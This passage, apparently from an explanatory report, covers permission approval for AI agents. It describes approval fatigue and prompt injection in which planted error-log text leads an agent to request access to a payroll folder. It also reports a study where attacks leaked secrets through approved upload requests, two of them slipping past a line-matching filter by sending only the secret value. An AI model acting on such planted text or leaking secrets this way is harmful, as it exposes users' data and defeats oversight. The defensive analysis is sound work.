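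Approving changes to an agent's access may not demand too much of people's attention. In one of Progent's tests, only 6% of rule updates widened the agent's access and so needed approval, while updates that narrowed it took effect automatically. But that test used office tasks with a fixed set of tools. An agent looking for a bug might request a new file every minute, which would bring back approval fatigue. Requesting a folder at a time would be less tiring but would expose more files.

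An attacker can also prompt the agent to request wider access. Shi and colleagues point out that legitimate and malicious reasons for access both reach the agent through the text it reads. If an error log mentions the payroll folder, the agent may ask to open it because the bug is there or because someone planted the line. Whoever approves the request has to compare it with the task. The agent's explanation is weak evidence because the same text may have shaped it.

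A coding agent can leak secrets through approved requests if nobody checks their contents. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, gave a coding agent tasks that included uploading a status report. A strict sandbox prevented all observed harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 legitimate tasks in one trial and 12 of 24 in another. When a program outside the sandbox sent approved requests for the agent, the uploads worked again, but so did attacks that hid a secret in a request to the approved service. A filter that compared whole lines with known secrets allowed all the legitimate tasks to succeed and stopped most of these leaks, but two attacks got through by sending the secret value without the rest of its line.
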